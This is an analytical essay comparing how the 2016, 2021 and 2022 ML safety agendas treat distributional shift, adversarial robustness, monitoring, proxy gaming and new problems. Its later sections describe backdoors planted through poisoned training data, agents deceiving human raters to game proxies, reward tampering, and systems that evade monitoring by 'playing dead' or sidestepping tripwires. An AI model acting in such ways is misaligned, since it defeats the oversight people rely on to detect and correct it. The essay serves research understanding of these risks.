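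Average accuracy also counts all errors equally, however harmful they are. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of ordinary images wrong, causing 1 unit of harm each time, and makes a rare error once in 100,000 images, causing 10,000 units. Ordinary errors then cause an average of 0.01 units of harm per image and the rare error causes 0.1, or about 91% of the total. A test on 10,000 images will usually contain no rare case and give an estimate of 0.01, which is eleven times too low. If the rare case appears once, the estimate will be about 1.01, roughly nine times too high. Importance weighting has a similar weakness, since the estimate can depend almost entirely on a few examples.

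Collecting more data helps, but there may always be rarer cases. If 1,000 situations each occur once in 100,000 images, a sample of 10,000 images will contain about 95 of them, a sample of 100,000 about 632, and a sample of a million nearly all. If another 1,000 situations each occur once in 10 million images, the sample of a million will contain only about 95 of those.

Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that large datasets were not enough, because models trained on internet data and petabytes of driving data still failed in unusual road situations. Taori, Dave and colleagues had tested 204 image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They found that training on larger and more varied data was the only method that helped with several natural shifts, but the best models were still far from closing the performance gap, and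 some models trained on 100 times as much data were no more robust.

### Robustness beyond the human level

The 2021 agenda argues that systems need to be more robust than people, because the 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 showed how badly even groups of people handle extreme events. According to the agenda, future systems will probably work in larger and more connected environments, where feedback will make extreme events more common. It also warns that developers have reasons to make systems partly robust but little incentive to prepare for events unlike any in the past.

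This argument is stronger for markets and pandemics than for roads. Most drivers know what to do about a stop sign on a shirt, so a car that handled strange scenes as well as a person would already be a large improvement. Testing for robustness beyond the human level is also difficult. If people can't agree on the right response to an event, researchers can't simply label the correct one, and may have to simulate the event and judge the system by the outcome.

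Hendrycks and colleagues wanted benchmarks that find a system's breaking point, with extreme shifts that cause large drops in accuracy and some cases that are hard even for people. For agents, they proposed environments in which random shocks permanently change later events. In Safety Gym, by contrast, a bad episode doesn't affect the next one, which starts with a new layout from the same distribution. They also wanted environments that respond to a system's outputs, so that researchers could study feedback like that behind the Flash Crash.

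"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" also calls for research beyond classification, on "competent errors". Its example is a digital assistant that knows how to book a flight with a credit card but chooses the wrong destination. The assistant would get full marks on a test of whether it can complete a booking. To find the error, researchers would have to check which goal it pursued in the new situation as well as how skilfully it acted.

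Because examples of rare events are scarce, the 2021 agenda suggests simulating them for training or altering existing data into forms that would be hard to collect naturally. It also says models should be able to adapt while in use, since nobody can anticipate everything. But if a system keeps learning, attackers can feed it bad data. The agenda cites the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft withdrew in 2016 after users got it to post offensive messages.

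### Attacks beyond small changes

The second robustness problem had a much larger literature. The agenda's appendix rates adversarial robustness as the least neglected of its twelve problems, but adds that robustness to unforeseen adversaries is fairly neglected. Most researchers measured an attacker's small change $\delta$ to an input with a $p$-norm:

$$\|\delta\|_p=\Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

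A classifier $f$ is robust at an input $x$ with correct answer $y$ if $f(x+\delta)=y$ for every change $\delta$ whose size $\|\delta\|_p$ is at most $\epsilon$. When $p=2$, the norm is the ordinary length of the change. As $p$ grows without limit, the norm approaches the infinity norm, which is the size of the largest change to any single number in the input.

These measures do not match what people notice. A small colour image might consist of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 0.03 is hard to see and gives a length of about 1.66. Turning one black pixel white changes three numbers by 1 and gives a length of about 1.73. The two changes are nearly the same size by length, but the second is 33 times larger by the infinity norm. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 would exceed a limit of 0.03 on each number, though nobody would think the object in it had changed.

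Hendrycks and colleagues accepted that simplified problems help research, but warned against concentrating on just one, such as defending against invisible changes to an input. A malicious program can get past a detector without resembling any particular harmless program, and someone can rotate a picture to evade a copyright filter. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted defences against visible changes and against attacks whose form the defender does not know in advance. This extends a 2018 complaint by Gilmer and colleagues that few real attackers have to keep their changes invisible.

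The 2021 agenda also proposed studying attackers with less access to the model. Many attacks require a full copy of the model, but a company may keep its model private and let outsiders see only its answers. An attacker then has to send many queries or build the attack without any. The agenda suggested that practical defences might be possible in these cases, even though defences against attackers with full access kept failing.

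Defenders may also have resources that the standard tests ignore. A self-driving car has several cameras, so an attacker who alters the image from one may make it inconsistent with the others. Defences could change during use as attackers adapt. Both ideas need testing against an attacker who knows about them. For instance, a false stop sign painted on a real wall will look consistent from every camera.

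Certification avoids part of this contest by proving that no input change within a stated limit can alter the model's output. If the proof is correct, an attacker gains nothing by searching harder within that limit. But the proof covers only those changes, so a copyright filter certified against small pixel changes may still miss a rotated image.

### The proposal to unify the two problems

At the end of the chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the two problems might be unified. Making systems robust to the worst environment an adversary can create may also make them more robust to bad environments that arise by chance. The discussion of this idea is two sentences long and cites two earlier papers, one from computer security and one from computer vision.

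The security paper, *Programming Satan's Computer* (Anderson and Needham, 1995), studies cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges of messages by which computers identify each other. Protocols of only a few messages had errors that went unnoticed for up to seventeen years. Anderson and Needham compared designing a protocol to programming a computer that gives subtly wrong answers at the worst possible moment. They hoped the lessons would also help with programming "Murphy's" computer, which goes wrong only by accident. Schneier's *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson* (2001) put more weight on the difference between the two, because an intelligent opponent makes a system fail in the worst way "again and again".

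One of their examples shows how a single fix can guard against both attacks and accidents. A British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card but did not link it to the account number. A criminal could write someone else's account number on his own card and withdraw the victim's money with his own PIN. Random damage to a card would hardly ever produce another customer's valid number. If the bank had encrypted the PIN and account number together, the cash machine would have rejected the forged card. It would probably also have rejected a card that the bank had encoded wrongly.

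### When robustness to an opponent covers chance

There is a simple mathematical reason to expect some carry-over. Suppose an adversary can choose any input in a set $S$, and chance picks inputs from the same set according to some distribution $q$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}[\ell(f(x),y)]\le \max_{(x,y)\in S}\ell(f(x),y)$$

The average penalty can't exceed the largest one, so a system that handles every input in $S$ will also handle inputs drawn at random from $S$, and its developers don't need to know how likely each input is. This would be very useful for rare events, whose probabilities are hard to estimate.

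Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, made the connection more precise for random noise. For a linear model, let $\mu$ be the share of noisy copies of an image that the model gets wrong, and let $\sigma$ be the typical size of the noise in each number. The distance from the original image to the nearest error is

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

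Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With noise of 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the original image. A typical noisy copy of an image of 3,072 numbers is 5.54 away, more than 20 times as far.

The formula implies that a small gain in worst-case robustness can greatly reduce chance errors. To cut the error rate from 1% to 1 in 100,000, a developer only has to move the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.43. Reducing chance errors helps much less against an attacker. A model that fails on just 1 in 100,000 noisy copies still has an error 13 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is, and the attacker can search for it.

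Neural networks are not linear, but those that Ford and colleagues tested came close to the formula. Adversarial training and training on noisy images each improved both kinds of robustness, though adversarial training did more to push the nearest errors away and training on noisy images did more to reduce errors in noise. Randomized smoothing, a certification method the agenda cites, also connects the two kinds of robustness. It takes a vote among a model's answers to many noisy copies of an input. If 99% of all copies with noise of 0.1 would get the same answer, no change to the input shorter than 0.23 can alter the result of the vote.

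Random noise is an unusually favourable case because chance and the adversary change the same pixels. Small pixel changes can't produce a snow-covered road or an overturned lorry, so the inequality doesn't cover them. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review of research on adversarial robustness, explains that natural shifts lack the precise definition that attacks have. Researchers can't evaluate the worst case when the distance used to build attacks doesn't match how natural images vary.

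Training against small changes may even encourage the wrong behavior in some rare events, because it rewards a model for keeping the same answer when an image hardly changes. A stop sign on an open gate can look much like one on a closed gate, but a self-driving car should respond to them differently.

### What experiments found

Taori and colleagues, including Carlini, tested whether adversarial training helps with natural changes to images. More accurate models usually do better on changed images too, so the researchers predicted each model's score on these images from its ordinary accuracy and measured how far the actual score exceeded the prediction. One test used groups of nearly identical video frames and scored each model on the frame it handled worst in each group.

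Adversarially trained models lost less accuracy when the frame changed, and they beat their predicted scores by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one set of videos and 4.9 on another. But the training also made them less accurate overall. On the worst frames, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary ones on the first set and 0.7 points less accurate on the second. More generally, robustness to artificial changes often brought little or no robustness to natural ones.

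The agenda's second source for unification was *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019), which searched for difficult photographs instead of altering easy ones. The team downloaded pictures from the internet and deleted those that two ResNet-50 networks could classify. This reduced 81,413 dragonfly pictures to 8,925, and after further filtering, people selected 80 clear ones. The full dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs. The standard ImageNet test set was too small a source because some of its categories had no pictures hard enough to pass the filter.

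The team estimated that people could correctly classify about 90% of the selected photographs, while a newly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% correctly. The network's score was low partly because of how the team chose the photographs, but networks with other designs also did badly. The photographs also revealed some shortcuts the networks had learned, such as associating shovels with snow.

Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 2.17% to 1.68%, a difference of about 37 photographs. Both networks failed on almost the whole test, so this is weak evidence that the training did harm, but there is no sign that it helped. Training on about ten times as much data raised accuracy to 11.41%, and some changes in network design helped more. *Natural Adversarial Examples* therefore supports searching real events for cases where models fail, but it does not suggest that resistance to tiny changes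 will protect a model in those cases.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, offer a possible explanation. They used an artificial visual task where they knew the right answer for every image and could approximate unlimited training data. The remaining ordinary errors were mostly close to the true boundary between categories, where people also find the images difficult. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes. When the attacker was limited to the kind of images the task produces, adversarial errors fell by 90%, and most of those left resembled ordinary errors.

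This suggests that many attacks exploit inputs that would almost never occur by chance. Correcting those errors is worthwhile for security but may do little for reliability. Security improvements seem more likely to carry over to reliability if the opponent searches among realistic events, for instance by choosing the traffic and weather in a driving simulator. Such an opponent would also reduce the sampling problem, since it could find a failure that occurs once in 100,000 drives without waiting for it to happen by chance. It would still miss anything the simulator can't represent.

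Later results on whether adversarial training helps with natural shifts are mixed. *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) found that some forms of it make models rely more on incidental features, which can reduce performance when those features change. For example, a classifier that recognizes shovels partly by the snow around them may do worse in summer. But *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reported that it helped models trained on recordings of individual birds identify birds in general background recordings. The effect seems to depend on the task and on the attacks used in training.

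The agenda's appendix also suggests the reverse, that preparing for Black Swans might help against adversaries, since adversaries could create unusual events or strike during one. Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) studied the related question of whether a defence still works once conditions have changed. In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, they trained models to resist attacks on several kinds of image and found that some of this resistance carried over to a kind the models had not seen. Visual similarity between the new and old images was a poor guide to how much carried over.

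### From estimators to stress tests

The two agendas approach uncertainty differently. Amodei and colleagues began their 2016 discussion of distributional shift with people flying a plane or looking after children for the first time, and said that a key skill is recognizing one's own ignorance. The rest of the discussion is mostly about statistical assumptions, and they hoped eventually to have "statistical assurances" about how often failures would happen.

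The 2021 robustness chapter contains no estimators and hardly any mathematical notation. Its proposals are to build difficult environments, find where systems break and strengthen them. The rest of the paper also borrows from safety engineering. It cites an estimate that people make about 75% of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development, and describes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which killed 346 people, as a result of shortcuts. It presents its four research areas as layers of protection, each of which may stop a hazard that another misses.

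The two agendas differ in emphasis. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had also called for stress tests and dangerous toy environments, and Hendrycks and colleagues still discussed calibration, but under monitoring rather than robustness.

The change of method suits the change of subject, because a Black Swan may break whatever assumption an estimator relies on. But stress tests don't show how often a system will fail in practice. If a car fails in 10 of 50 invented emergencies, its developers learn which situations to work on. They can't conclude that it will fail in 20% of real emergencies, or say how often real emergencies will occur. Certification comes closer to the contracts that Amodei and colleagues wanted, but the 2021 chapter includes it only as a defence against adversaries.

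## What was added, merged, divided and dropped

Calibration was among the parts of the 2016 work on distributional shift that were no longer classed under robustness by 2021. The table shows what happened to the five 2016 problems, and to security and abuse, which the 2016 agenda listed as related topics but did not cover.

| 2016 | Nearest place in 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Distributional shift: perform well on new data | Robustness: Black Swans and tail risks | Divided; this part kept, with more stress on extreme events |
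| Distributional shift: know when performance is bad | Monitoring: anomaly detection and representative outputs | Divided; this part merged with misuse detection and honesty |
| Distributional shift: act cautiously or ask for help | A few sentences under monitoring and alignment | Mostly dropped |
| Safe exploration | A few lines under unintended consequences | Dropped as a named problem; the remnant merged with side effects |
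| Negative side effects | Alignment: unintended consequences | Kept and widened |
| Reward hacking | Alignment: proxy gaming | Kept, renamed and tied to adversarial robustness; some parts lost |
| Scalable oversight | Parts of representative outputs and proxy gaming | Dropped as a named problem |
| Security (outside the five) | Robustness: adversarial robustness | Promoted |
| Abuse (outside the five) | Anomaly detection; machine learning for cybersecurity | Promoted and divided |
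| No counterpart | Backdoors, hidden capabilities, competent errors | Added |

Hendrycks and colleagues said little about what they had taken from the 2016 agenda, writing only that some of their themes extended earlier ones, "such as Robustness and some portions of Alignment". They did not mention monitoring, although they had moved half of what Amodei and colleagues wanted from work on distributional shift into that theme. They may have left it out just for brevity, since "such as" allows for other examples.

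Nearly everything about outside attackers is an addition to the five 2016 problems. Security and abuse seem better described as promoted, because the 2016 agenda had named both and set them aside.

### Hazards, exposure and vulnerability

The reasoning behind the 2021 grouping is in a footnote to the appendix. It treats risk as a product of three quantities:

$$\text{risk}=\text{prevalence of the hazard}\times\text{exposure to it}\times\text{harm it does}$$

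The wet floor example shows how the parts combine. Suppose an office corridor is wet for a tenth of the day, 200 people cross it daily, and one wet crossing in 1,000 causes an injury. About 20 people a day cross while it is wet, so someone gets hurt every 50 days on average. A fan that halves the drying time (systemic safety) lengthens that to 100 days. A warning sign that also turns away four people in five (monitoring) lengthens it to 500, and making the remaining walkers half as likely to get hurt (robustness) lengthens it to 1,000. A floor that is not slippery when wet could be added to represent alignment.

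In robustness research, the machine learning system is like the walker in this example, and the wet floor is like a strange road scene or an attack. In alignment research, the system is like the wet floor, because a robot with a bad objective is a hazard to other people no matter how well it withstands hazards itself.

The multiplication also makes the layers look more independent than they may be. Suppose a classifier gets 30% of unfamiliar inputs wrong and a detector fails to flag 10% of them. If the failures are unrelated, 3% of unfamiliar inputs cause an error with no warning. If the detector misses only inputs that the classifier also gets wrong, the figure is 10%. Such overlap could easily occur when the detector relies on the same network as the classifier. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had already warned in 2016 that learned safety checks can fail silently on unfamiliar data.

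### How distributional shift was divided

Under the 2016 agenda, a model was supposed to often perform well on new data and to detect when it was performing badly. By the reasoning in the 2021 agenda's footnote, these two goals belong in different sections, because performing well makes a system less vulnerable, while detecting poor performance helps people reduce the system's exposure to hazards.

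In the monitoring chapter, Hendrycks and colleagues start from the idea that powerful systems might be run by high reliability organizations, which operate nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and air traffic control and have been relatively successful at avoiding catastrophes. An anomaly detector would warn their operators of potential hazards. It would have to catch most anomalies without raising many false alarms, because operators who hear too many will start to ignore them.

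When anomalies are rare, a detector needs a very low false alarm rate for most of its alarms to be real. A fleet of cars might process 10 million images a day, 100 of which show a stop sign on a shirt. A detector that caught 95 of the 100 and raised a false alarm on 1% of the other images would produce about 100,000 false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 1,050 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 105,000. The 2016 discussion of distributional shift did not cover false alarms.

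Detectors in 2021 were far from this standard. Hendrycks and colleagues reported that detectors for large images could not reliably flag previously unseen random noise. The researchers also wanted detectors to help explain how an anomaly arose, locate it, and determine whether it was a nuisance or a hazard.

Calibration changed less. The 2021 agenda treats calibration on data unlike the training data as harder and more important than calibration on ordinary test data. Amodei and colleagues had proposed testing something close to this with speech recognizers. But they wanted calibration partly so that a model could act cautiously on its own when uncertain, whereas in 2021 its main purpose is to help a human monitor decide when to trust a system or override it. The later agenda also extends calibration to language. For example, a forecasting model might state how likely an event is if another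 event happens and how likely it is otherwise, and a model that writes whole paragraphs might attach a confidence to them.

"Representative outputs" combines calibration with honesty, and honesty was not part of the 2016 problem. A speech recognizer that is confidently wrong about a noisy recording has no better answer to give. Hendrycks and colleagues were also concerned about language models that sometimes give a worse answer than they could, or that invent fluent explanations and change them when asked again. A model could be well calibrated on simple questions and still do this. The researchers suggested looking for inconsistencies, because a model that contradicts itself can't be asserting only what it believes.

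In the 2021 agenda, anomaly detection covers people who misuse a system as well as unfamiliar inputs, which the 2016 agenda already included. The argument for combining them is that malicious users have a reason to try new strategies, because familiar ones are easier to spot. An important difference is that unfamiliar inputs are not usually disguised, whereas someone planning a cyberattack may try to make each request look ordinary, possibly with the help of machine learning.

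The appendix's ratings suggest that detection did not lose importance when it was moved out of robustness. All three monitoring problems have the highest of three importance ratings, and both robustness problems have the middle one. Anomaly detection is also the only one of the twelve problems listed as helping against all five of the appendix's kinds of hazard: known unknowns, unknown unknowns, hazards that emerge as systems grow, long-tail events, and adversaries.

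### What was left of safe exploration

In its latest version, from June 2022, "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" uses the words "safe exploration" only in the reference list. The closest it comes to discussing the problem is a sentence under unintended consequences, near the end of the alignment chapter, which suggests teaching systems to obey constraints, "be less brazen, and act cautiously". That sentence cites the 2019 paper by Ray and colleagues that introduced the Safety Gym benchmark, and *Trial without Error*, a 2018 paper by Saunders and colleagues on human intervention in reinforcement learning. Human intervention had been one of the six approaches to safe exploration in the 2016 agenda.

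A second, less obvious remnant appears just before it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted agents to prefer actions they can easily reverse. Amodei and colleagues had discussed reversibility under safe exploration, as a way to let an agent make mistakes and recover while it learns. In 2021 it serves mainly to limit side effects, because irreversible actions leave people with fewer options and often destroy things that could have been valuable later.

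Read literally, the 2021 description of unintended consequences could cover exploration accidents, because it concerns outcomes that neither the designer nor the agent intended. A robot that loses reward for electrical damage, but puts a wet mop in a socket because it does not yet know what will happen, fits this description rather well. It arguably fits better than the 2016 example of the broken vase, since a robot with no penalty for breaking vases is indifferent to them. However, the 2021 examples are websites that addicted their users and pollution from well-meant technologies. Neither involves harm that an agent does while learning, and the proposals do not distinguish a constraint that holds throughout training from one that holds only afterwards.

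Safety during training differs from safety afterwards, because two agents can end up with the same safe behaviour after causing very different amounts of damage. The gridworld agents that Leike and colleagues tested in 2017 entered the water more than 100 times before they learned to cross their island safely. None of the twelve problems in the 2021 agenda is specifically about such accidents during training.

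The robustness chapter also discusses exploration without naming it. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted models to adapt during use and "improve from novel experiences". An agent that does this may have to try actions whose results it can't predict while real people are around it. The only danger they discuss there is that attackers might feed the system bad data.

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gives no reason for leaving out safe exploration, in either its section on related agendas or its appendix. The result is a little odd, because Amodei and colleagues had thought safe exploration was probably the most studied of their five problems, and what remains of it now falls under unintended consequences, which the 2021 appendix rates as having few papers and poor prospects for progress. That rating covers unintended consequences as a whole, so it is little evidence about research on exploration.

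Scalable oversight also lost its heading in the 2021 agenda. The 2016 version centred on agents that see their true reward only occasionally and must otherwise learn from signals that are easier to obtain, such as whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The 2021 agenda does not cover this type of training, but it calls for systems that can verify statements people would need too long to check, and mentions using an adversarial process to find out whether a model's assertions are true.

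### Attackers and optimizers

Both agendas name areas of research that they "strongly support" but leave to others. In 2016 these were privacy, security, fairness, economics and policy. In 2021 they were policy, privacy, fairness and ethics. The 2021 agenda covers security itself, both in the chapter on robustness and elsewhere. Its appendix lists six of the twelve problems as reducing hazards from "adversaries and deception", which includes any person, system or force that aims to attack, subvert or deceive.

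Because this definition includes systems, it also covers a trained agent that exploits its own reward. Amodei and colleagues had made this connection when discussing adversarial counterexamples to learned rewards, but they treated these as one of several causes of reward hacking. Hendrycks and colleagues made the connection central. They argued that a system that encodes a proxy, meaning any measurable stand-in for what people want, has to withstand optimizers, and they treated this as a form of adversarial robustness. They asked researchers to keep testing learned reward functions for loopholes, much as others test classifiers.

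A calculation shows why an optimizer resembles an attacker. Suppose a learned reward function scores a robot's cleaning plans, which are all equally good, with independent random errors that follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. If the robot picks a plan at random, the error in its score averages zero. If it picks the highest-scoring of 100 plans, that score will be too high by about 2.5 on average. With 10,000 plans the excess is about 3.9, and with a million it is about 4.9. The reward function is equally accurate in each case, but picking the highest score from more plans tends to select one with a larger error in its favour.

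Real errors can be much worse than a bell curve would predict. The 2016 agenda mentioned learned rewards with "pathologically high values" in some direction, and a strong search is likely to find those values.

Human approval can also serve as a proxy, and an agent can raise its score by deceiving the people who give it. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore wanted to use monitoring against proxy gaming, for example with anomaly detectors that detect deception or unexpected behaviour and help decide when to stop an agent.

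Proxy gaming is narrower than reward hacking was. Amodei and colleagues had listed ten possible remedies, including a cap on total reward and a sandbox to isolate the agent from its reward signal. The 2021 discussion relies on robustness and monitoring, and it omits the case in which an agent tampers with the mechanism that delivers its reward, such as the sensor that counts the score in a board game. A more robust reward network would not prevent this, because the agent would replace the network's output instead of looking for errors in it.

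The 2016 agenda treats feedback loops as a source of reward hacking. For example, an advertising system might show popular ads in larger type, which attracts more clicks and makes those ads even more popular. The 2021 agenda instead discusses feedback loops under rare events, with the Flash Crash as an example, and under unintended consequences, as a danger to people who use recommender systems.

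### Problems that were new in 2021

Backdoors are probably the clearest addition. An attacker might train a face recognition system to work properly except that it lets anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery into the building. Unlike an adversarial example, which exploits an error the attacker finds in a finished model, a backdoor is an error the attacker creates in advance.

Ordinary testing is almost useless for finding backdoors. If one image in a billion contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 random images has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including one. Even careful developers may end up with a backdoored model, since they increasingly train on text, code and pictures from public websites. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that an attacker might need to upload only a few poisoned items, and that one compromised model could pass its backdoor on to many others built from it.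 They proposed contests in which some researchers plant backdoors and others look for them.

The 2021 agenda puts backdoors under monitoring and adversarial examples under robustness. This seems to be because researchers look for backdoors by inspecting a model or its data, whereas they try to train models to withstand adversarial examples. Someone who uses a model to protect a building has to consider both, but will find them in separate sections.

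The 2021 agenda also adds hidden capabilities. Amodei and colleagues worried that a model would do worse on new inputs than its developers believed, but by 2021 it was clear that a model could also do more than they believed. Larger versions of the language model GPT-3 learned arithmetic without specific training in it. After an image system was released, users discovered that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" to their requests improved its pictures. A fixed test won't reveal an ability that nobody thought to test. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted large research groups to scan their models for dangerous abilities, and suggested planting known ones to check that the scans work.

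*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) warns that some hidden behaviour might evade monitoring. It gives the example of digital organisms that evolved to detect when researchers were observing them and to "play dead" until the observation was over. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) had raised a similar concern about tripwires, which are deliberate vulnerabilities that a well-behaved agent would leave alone. A capable enough agent, it warned, might see through a tripwire, avoid it, and do less obvious harm elsewhere.

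Competent errors, in which an agent capably carries out the wrong routine, are harder to classify as new. The 2016 agenda had a case of this kind, a robot that learned to use harsh cleaning materials on factory floors and would do damage with them in an office, but treated it as an ordinary result of distributional shift. Hendrycks and colleagues named the failure and wanted benchmarks for it. Their robustness chapter covers it, but it overlaps with a problem in their alignment chapter, systems whose internal goals come to steer them instead of the objective their designers wrote down. They cite the same 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, *Risks from Learned Optimization*, for both. An assistant that skilfully books a flight to the wrong city could be an example of either.

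### Three cases with the cleaning robot

Three examples illustrate the effect of these changes. The first two, a robot washing a pet and a robot putting a mop in an electrical socket, come from the 2016 agenda. The third, in which a person fools the robot's camera, shows how the treatment of attackers changed.

| Case | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot washes a pet with soap | Distributional shift | Black Swans and tail risks; anomaly detection; representative outputs; unintended consequences |
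| The robot puts a wet mop in a socket while learning | Safe exploration | Unintended consequences, loosely |
| A person deliberately fools the camera | Security, outside the five | Adversarial robustness; anomaly detection; hidden functionality if the person planted a backdoor |

Suppose the robot has never seen a cat and washes one. Its cleaning skills still work in this unfamiliar situation, so the accident is a competent error as well as a distributional shift. In 2016, a researcher working on distributional shift would have been responsible for preventing the whole accident, from recognizing the cat as unfamiliar to leaving it alone or asking someone. In 2021, one researcher might train the robot on simulated homes with unusual contents, another might build a detector that flags the cat, and a third might make the robot less sure that the cat is a dirty object. Someone working on unintended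 consequences might teach it to prefer actions it can undo. Some of these efforts could succeed on their own terms without protecting the cat. For example, a detector might raise a correct alert that the operator reads ten minutes later, too late to stop the robot.

The 2016 example of a robot putting a wet mop in an electrical socket is harder to place in the 2021 agenda. A constraint against putting wet things in sockets would work, but a designer would have to anticipate the danger. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had objected to hard-coded rules for the same reason. Anomaly detection is a poor fit because almost everything is new to a robot that has just started learning. The detector would flag nearly every action, and a robot that avoided flagged actions would learn very little. Safe exploration requires a way to tell which unfamiliar actions are worth trying, and a detector that measures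 only unfamiliarity doesn't provide one.

In the last case, a person holds up a printed pattern that makes the robot see a clean floor where there is a spill. The 2016 agenda left this problem to security researchers. If the robot had instead learned to point its camera at a clean wall, the 2016 agenda would have called it reward hacking. The 2021 agenda covers both problems under robustness. It includes work on vision systems that withstand the printed pattern, perhaps by comparing several cameras, and on rewards that hold up when the robot searches for loopholes. But if the person had poisoned the training data so that the robot ignores spills near a certain badge, the 2021 agenda would class the problem under monitoring instead.

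### What the division gains and loses

Separating detection from performance lets researchers work on a detector without having to improve the model it monitors, and use the detector for more purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues mention in their conclusion that anomaly detection can help identify proxy gaming and suspicious network activity as well as unexpected events. A 2016 researcher who saw detection only as half of the distributional shift problem might not have looked for these uses.

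Separating the two requirements, which the 2016 goal put on the same model, also makes it easier to overlook how they work together. Suppose one robot misjudges 20% of unfamiliar objects and its detector flags 80% of those mistakes, leaving unflagged mistakes on 4% of the objects. A newer robot misjudges only 10%, but its mistakes are subtler and its detector flags only half of them, leaving 5% unflagged. The newer robot would rank higher on a robustness benchmark, but an owner who relies on the alarms would be slightly worse off with it.

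The largest loss is probably the discussion of how a system should respond once it detects a shift. Amodei and colleagues discussed this separately, including what a system should do when there is no time to ask a person. The 2021 monitoring chapter mentions that a detector can trigger a fail-safe policy and flag a case for a person, but only in one sentence of a passage about malicious users. The conclusion gives half a sentence to fail-safes for unexpected events, and neither passage discusses how to design one.

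This gap affects the 2021 scheme's own logic. In the wet-floor example, the risk falls because people heed the sign. Likewise, an anomaly detector reduces exposure only if a person or another part of the system responds in time. It may be fair to assume a timely response in a control room with trained staff, which is roughly the setting Hendrycks and colleagues had in mind. The assumption is much weaker for a robot alone in an office or a car that has a second to react.

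The monitoring chapter also omits the idea that an agent could reduce its own uncertainty, for instance by moving closer to a speaker it can't hear. The detectors it describes pass their warnings to people or trigger a fixed fallback. In the 2016 agenda, this kind of active information gathering connected distributional shift to safe exploration. The 2021 agenda puts detection under monitoring and reduces exploration to a few lines under alignment, so no single problem covers both.

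## 2022 to 2026: Which of the changes later agendas kept

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote, lists one problem under robustness, where the 2021 agenda had two. It covers many of the same topics as that agenda for readers concerned with existential risk, meaning events that would kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. It keeps the same four headings and again rates twelve problems. The one problem under robustness is adversarial robustness, and no problem on the list is called Black Swans or tail risks.

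Rare events still come up in the text. The introduction to robustness mentions unforeseen and highly impactful events as well as adversarial ones, and notes that petabytes of driving data had not been enough for Tesla to solve the problem. Anomaly detection also covers unexpected rare events. The list therefore includes work on detecting rare events, but no named problem about coping with them. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues had wanted a model to do both.

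*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* does not explain the omission. It calls its list incomplete and includes only problems that researchers can study experimentally without causing "capabilities externalities", side effects that make AI systems more capable in general.

### How the ratings changed

Both lists give each problem one to three dots for importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and colleagues defined the dots in the appendix to the 2021 agenda:

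| Dots | Importance: progress would reduce the risk of | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Catastrophes | Among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences | Even a large effort would probably achieve little for now |
| 2 | Potential permanent catastrophes, directly | Some attention, or closely related work is common | Steady progress is likely |
| 3 | More plausible permanent catastrophes, directly | Few papers | A large effort would bring easy gains |

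In the next table, a rating of "2, 1, 2" means two dots for importance, one for neglectedness and two for tractability.

| Problem in 2021 | Rating | Nearest problem in 2022 | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black Swans and tail risks | 2, 2, 2 | None | |
| Adversarial robustness | 2, 1, 2 | Adversarial robustness | 3, 1, 2 |
| Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 3 | Anomaly detection | 3, 2, 2 |
| Representative outputs | 3, 2, 2 | Interpretable uncertainty | 2, 1, 2 |
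| | | Honest AI (now under alignment) | 3, 3, 2 |
| Proxy gaming | 3, 2, 2 | Possible future area | Not rated |
| Unintended consequences | 2, 3, 1 | Irreversibility, a possible future area | Not rated |

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* gave adversarial robustness a third dot for importance, even though it was still one of the most crowded topics. The paper notes that one adversarial robustness paper had more than 10,000 citations, while the most cited paper on anomaly detection had little more than 1,000. It justifies the third dot on the grounds that safe superintelligence would require high reliability. It also warns that an optimizer could exploit errors in the AI systems that score or monitor it.

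In 2022 proxy gaming was dropped from the list because it was "not clearly an area in its own right". It looked more like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the search for hidden abilities, applied to systems that take sequences of actions. The 2021 agenda had made much the same argument. Reward hacking had been one of the five problems in 2016, so dropping proxy gaming took the merger a step further.

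The extra dot is weak evidence that anyone changed their mind. Hendrycks and colleagues still gave adversarial robustness two dots for importance when they revised their paper in June 2022, so both ratings were current in the same year, and Hendrycks contributed to both. The two lists also had different readers, and the 2022 one was specifically about existential risk.

Calibration, by contrast, dropped from three dots to two for importance once it was separated from honesty, and it had only one for neglectedness. It had been a large part of the 2016 agenda's goal for work on distributional shift, but it was now rated less important than resistance to attackers, which was not among that agenda's five problems.

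### Where other agendas put the three problems

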